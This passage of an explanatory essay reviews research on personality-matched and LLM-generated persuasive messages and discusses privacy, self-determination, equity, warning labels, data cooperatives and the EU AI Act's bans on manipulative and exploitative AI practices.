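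Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from matching in their 2024 study. Teeny and Matz responded with a letter, *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion*. Hackenburg and Margetts's *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) called for more robust measurement. Asking "when" has some merit, because the effects of matching vary so much between studies. But almost any null result is compatible with the idea that matching works under other conditions, so researchers can test that idea only if they say in advance where they expect matching to work and where they don't.

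Other early results suggest that any gain over a good generic message is small. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two such studies. In one, by Argyle and colleagues, messages from the language model GPT-3 changed attitudes, but personalized messages did only modestly better than a well-written generic one. In the other, GPT-4 did about as well as political campaign professionals, but tailoring its messages to particular kinds of people brought limited gains on average.

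Meguellati and colleagues' experiments compare language models with people, not matched messages with generic ones. In the first, 400 participants saw ads written for people high in openness or neuroticism. The language model's ads did about as well as those by human experts, and participants chose them 51.1 percent of the time. In a second study, with 800 participants, the ads used general techniques, such as citing an authority or mentioning that a product is scarce, and participants chose the model's ads 59.1 percent of the time. The two studies differed in other ways, so this does not show that general appeals beat personality matching. But it does suggest that language models can also improve generic messages, so a test of matching should compare matched messages with these improved generic ones.

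Studies of the general persuasiveness of language models can't show whether matching adds anything either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found virtually no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people across seven studies, but only one of its 12 comparisons involved personalized messages.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, came closer to isolating personalization. They ran two preregistered experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, in which people read six social media posts asking for donations to different charities. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. In the first experiment, the language model GPT-4.5 and the human writers got the same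 instructions for all posts, except that those for the generic posts didn't ask them to tailor the post to an audience. Participants could then divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities, so the researchers measured actual giving, though with very little money at stake.

In both experiments, posts by the model raised slightly more money than posts by people. Personalized posts beat generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first, where posts written for the wrong kind of person did worse. The human writers in the first experiment were students and graduates trained in behavioral science. Those in the second were ordinary Americans who were paid according to how well their posts did and who wrote the personalized posts for people like themselves.

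These results provide little evidence about targeting by personality inferred from digital footprints. The participants had reported their own age, gender, politics and religiosity, so the researchers didn't have to guess, and politics and religion may divide people more sharply than extraversion does. The models in all of these experiments are also several generations old. Newer models probably write both personalized and generic messages better, so the gap between the two could just as well shrink as grow.

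## Protecting people from manipulation and unequal treatment

*Personality Science in the Digital Age* discusses three ethical concerns, which arise at different points in an intervention: privacy, self-determination and equity. A company can invade someone's privacy by estimating their traits, before it sends any message. The message can then push that person toward something that benefits only the sender. A well-meant program can also miss the people who need it most.

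### Privacy and the purpose of the data

Most online services rely on notice and consent, where the company describes in its terms and conditions what it will do with people's data, and people agree or go elsewhere. Matz, Appel and Kosinski (2020), in *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting*, call this practice outdated. In an LSE Business Review blog post about their article, they explain that most people don't know what others can infer from their data. Someone who lets an app record their location may not realize that the record could contain signs of depression or of how much money they have.

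The three researchers prefer to judge privacy by contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, data should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared them. Suppose a runner shares her location with an app to measure how far she runs. If the app's owner sells the record to an insurer, and the insurer uses it to estimate her risk of depression, the sale breaks those norms, even though the data are the same and she agreed to let the app collect them.

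In the blog post, the researchers describe a violation as a use that differs from what the user consented to. This seems weaker than the theory, because a company could get around it by listing every possible purpose in its terms. Norms are harder to get around. For example, patients expect a clinic not to sell their records, whatever they signed. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) presents the theory as an alternative to notice and consent, and argues that clearer privacy policies won't be enough.

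New services often have no settled norms, but a designer can ask people what they would accept. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey cited in the blog post, 75 percent of social media users approved of targeting for event recommendations, but only 37 percent approved of it for political messages. A survey like this could reveal a privacy problem before launch. After launch, the problem is harder to notice because users rarely see what a company has inferred about them, so someone has to trace where the data go.

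Matz, Appel and Kosinski recommend privacy by design, which means building protection into a service from the start. For example, a company would use people's data for a given purpose only if they opted in, so they wouldn't have to find the setting and opt out. Defaults matter because people's behavior doesn't match their stated concern about privacy. In a 2015 survey, 93 percent of Americans said it was important to control who can get information about them, but few people read privacy policies.

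In a 2025 interview with the podcast Coaching for Leaders, Matz also recommended federated learning. Normally, a streaming service copies everyone's viewing history to its own server and fits a recommendation model there. With federated learning, the service sends the model to each user's phone, which updates it with the owner's history and returns only the update. The history stays on the phone, so a breach of the company's servers would expose less data. But federated learning doesn't limit what the company uses the model for. The model could still infer on the phone that its owner is anxious and select an ad that exploits that anxiety.

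### Self-determination and the sender's purpose

Matz describes the SaverLife experiment as using a marketing technique to help people save instead of spend. The users had joined a savings app and consented to the personality questionnaire, so the emails served a goal they had chosen. A lender could use the same kind of profile to find impulsive people and offer them expensive loans just before payday, profiting from a weakness they would probably rather not have.

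The 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* contain a similar contrast. In the Commission's view, an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language faster is not manipulative if it is open about this and users freely agree, but a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy is.

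Many interventions fall between these cases. A health agency may want people to exercise without having asked whether they want to, and someone who does want to save may still resent an email that plays on fears for their family. One practical test is to tell people how the sender chose their message and ask if they want more like it. If many say no, the program probably depended on people not knowing how their messages were chosen.

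Matz (2023), in *What Psychological Targeting Can Do*, an article for Harvard Business Review, advises companies to be transparent, get consumers' consent and collect as little data as possible. In the podcast interview, she cites a project with Hilton in which guests could log in with their social media accounts to get a traveler profile and recommendations based on it. Showing people their profile is also useful because, she says, the models make mistakes about individuals.

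For data collection, she suggests a thought experiment that Apple apparently uses, the "evil Steve test". A team imagines that a new chief executive wants to exploit users, and asks whether it would still be comfortable collecting the same data. If not, the team redesigns the product.

### Whether warnings help

Transparency protects people only if they can do something with the information. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with political ads, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They chose participants from the top or bottom 30 percent for openness and showed each of them 15 ads without images. Five ads did not match the person's level of openness, five matched it, and five matched it and came with a popup that the person had to close. In the second and third experiments, the popup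 warned that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably because of microtargeting.

Participants rated the ads on a five-point scale, with these estimated averages:

| Participants | Non-targeted ads | Targeted ads with a warning | Targeted ads without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

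The warning made a statistically significant difference only in the third experiment (p = .046). Carrella and colleagues consider even this difference negligible, because the plausible effects of the warning lay within 0.126 points of zero in all three experiments. That definition is generous, since the whole advantage of targeted ads was only about 0.15 to 0.22 points. Averaging the three results, with more weight on the more precise ones, suggests that the warning lowered ratings by about 0.04 points, or roughly a quarter of the advantage, so warnings may help a little but leave most of the advantage in place.

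A warning might work better or worse outside the experiment. Participants knew that the researchers had used answers they gave in a survey, which people tend to mind less than covert tracking. Some may have read the popup as a sign that the ad was right for them. The researchers also measured how persuasive people found the ads, but not whether they clicked on or shared them, so they can't rule out that a warning makes people less likely to do either.

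Another approach is to help people recognize targeting. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) asked participants to fill in a short questionnaire about their own personality. In two experiments with 828 people in total, this improved their accuracy at spotting ads aimed at them by up to 26 percentage points, even when they got no feedback on their answers. Just reading a description of the trait didn't help. But the study measured detection, not persuasion, and the popup experiments suggest that people can know an ad targets them and still find it persuasive.

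### Managing data together

In *Psychological Targeting*, an essay for Columbia Business School, Matz (2023) argues that nobody has the knowledge, time and energy to police the use of their own data. She proposes data trusts or cooperatives, small organizations that manage their members' data and have a legal duty to act in the members' interest.

Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes let a cooperative manage their health data, and a company asks to use the data to personalize an exercise app. A single patient could hardly negotiate with the company, but the cooperative's staff can read the terms once for everyone, ask an expert what the company could infer from the data, and refuse or demand changes.

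Matz made the case more strongly in the 2025 interview about her book *Mindmasters*. She said she had become more pessimistic about what consumers can do, and called managing one's own data "an impossible burden". She has thought about the topic almost daily for over a decade and still accepts cookies without reading the details. She now thinks regulators and business leaders have to act. This is consistent with her advice to get consent, but it suggests that consent is a minimum and that a company can't use it to pass responsibility on to its users.

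Cooperatives have limits too. Carrella and colleagues mention that platforms can build "shadow profiles" by predicting information about people who don't use them. A cooperative can't withhold data that its members never gave anyone, so it would also need general rules on what companies may infer.

### Equity and the people a program misses

A program can fail people because they don't have access to it, because it misjudges them, or because they can't act on its advice. The share of people in need whom it helps is roughly

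share with access × share correctly identified × share able to act

Suppose the three shares for a mental health app are 80, 70 and 50 percent in cities and 60, 60 and 30 percent in rural areas. Multiplying them shows that the app helps 28 percent of the people who need it in cities and about 11 percent in rural areas. Raising the model's accuracy in rural areas from 60 to 70 percent, the same as in cities, would increase the share of people helped there only to about 13 percent. Reporting all three shares for each group would show where the biggest problem is.

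Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well* that a single accuracy figure can be misleading. They used phone location data to predict who had at least mild depressive symptoms. Among 57 students at one university, their model had an AUC of 0.82. This means it would give a student with symptoms a higher risk score than a student without them 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among 5,262 app users across the United States, the same procedure had an AUC of only 0.57, slightly worse than the 0.59 achieved using demographic information alone.

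The researchers found no strong bias against minority groups, although rural users were repeatedly among the groups with the lowest accuracy. This offers little reassurance because the model worked badly for nearly everyone. Training separate models for different groups didn't help; their average AUC was 0.52. Even the national sample was not very representative, because it consisted of volunteers who had downloaded a mood-tracking app, and 89 percent of them were 35 or younger.

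Matz co-wrote this study but still sees promise in location data. In the 2025 interview, she suggested using it to notice when someone leaves home less than usual, as an early warning, not a diagnosis. The 2021 study compared people with one another. Comparing them with their own past might work better, but that needs its own test in a large, varied sample.

The study's data are from 2018 to 2020, and phones and models have changed since, but later reviews describe similar weaknesses in the evidence. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review of research that tracks mental health through digital devices, includes a study of only 16 people and others limited to stable or mildly ill outpatients. *How do machine learning models perform in the detection of depression*, a review of studies of undergraduates, rates the quality of evidence as very low in every study, partly because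 most of the datasets do not seem to represent college students adequately.

Müller and colleagues point out that older, rural and less affluent people may be underrepresented in smartphone samples. Those without a suitable phone miss out on the intervention as well as the research, and better models can't solve that problem. A public program should therefore also offer another way to take part, such as a phone line or a clinic.

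People's ability to act depends on money, time and local services. An app may correctly detect that someone is depressed, but their town may have no available therapist. An organization that keeps improving its messages then is treating the problem as low motivation when the person lacks resources.

### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act contains two bans relevant to psychological targeting. They have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

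The first ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if the provider doesn't intend these effects.

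The second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first, it applies only if the system substantially affects behavior and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that people were less able to make an informed decision.

Ordinary personality matching usually falls under neither ban. The European Commission says that using AI to tailor ads to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative. An email that encourages introverts to save for time alone is very unlikely to cause significant harm, and it may not involve an AI system if people wrote it and used a simple rule to choose the recipients. But the Commission does count highly persuasive messages based on personal data as manipulation if their influence causes significant harm.

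Personality traits are also missing from the second ban's list of vulnerabilities. The Commission's examples of exploitation include using AI to advertise predatory loans in low-income postal codes, because this targets people's economic situation. If a system instead found highly neurotic people and frightened them into ruinous investments, regulators would probably have to rely on the first ban. A warning label wouldn't necessarily protect the company using the system, since that ban also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist.

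Because the ban requires significant harm, it does not fully protect self-determination. For example, the Commission considers a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking outside the ban, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefits are large. A smoker who never agreed to this might reasonably object. Other laws offer some of the missing protection, as EU consumer law does not require significant harm and data protection law still applies. For online political ads, a separate regulation requires explicit consent to targeting and allows only personal data collected from the people themselves.

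The bans also do little about unequal access or accuracy. The Commission doesn't regard an app as exploiting disabled people just because they can't use it, or a system as exploiting poor people just because biased training data made it work worse for them. It does see exploitation if a company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against people in a vulnerable economic situation and is likely to harm them significantly, but does nothing about it. A third ban, on social scoring, can apply when an AI system scores people on inferred personality and the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It might cover a landlord who uses such a system to reject tenants because their posts suggest low conscientiousness.

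The bans exempt some research on manipulative techniques before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A field experiment on an app's users may therefore have to comply with them. The Commission's guidelines on the bans are non-binding, and authoritative interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

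### Whether weak effects make the worry idle

These protections might seem unnecessary if matching barely changes behavior. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues that personalization is nowhere near a "manipulation machine", because the difference between two ads is typically far larger than the difference between personalized and non-personalized versions of the same ad. This is a good reason not to blame election results on personality profiles without further evidence.

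Small effects can add up. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a simulation in which better matching persuaded an additional 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw an ad. The simulation counted people as persuaded if their rating of the ad passed the middle of a five-point scale, and few of them would change their vote. If one in 50 did, that would be about 50 votes per 100,000 people, which would matter only in a very close election. Opposing campaigns could use the same method and cancel out part of the effect.

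An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. A gambling ad matched to impulsive people may have no effect on 999 out of 1,000 readers but lead the other one to gamble away their savings. An experiment that measures average spending could easily miss this, so researchers should also look for rare but severe losses.

Profiling can harm people even when no message persuades anyone. A company that infers from location data that someone is depressed could sell that inference or lose it in a data breach, even if it never persuades the person to buy anything. Inaccurate models reveal less about people, which limits the loss of privacy, but their errors can cause other harm. For example, an employer might turn down an applicant because a model wrongly labeled them as depressed.
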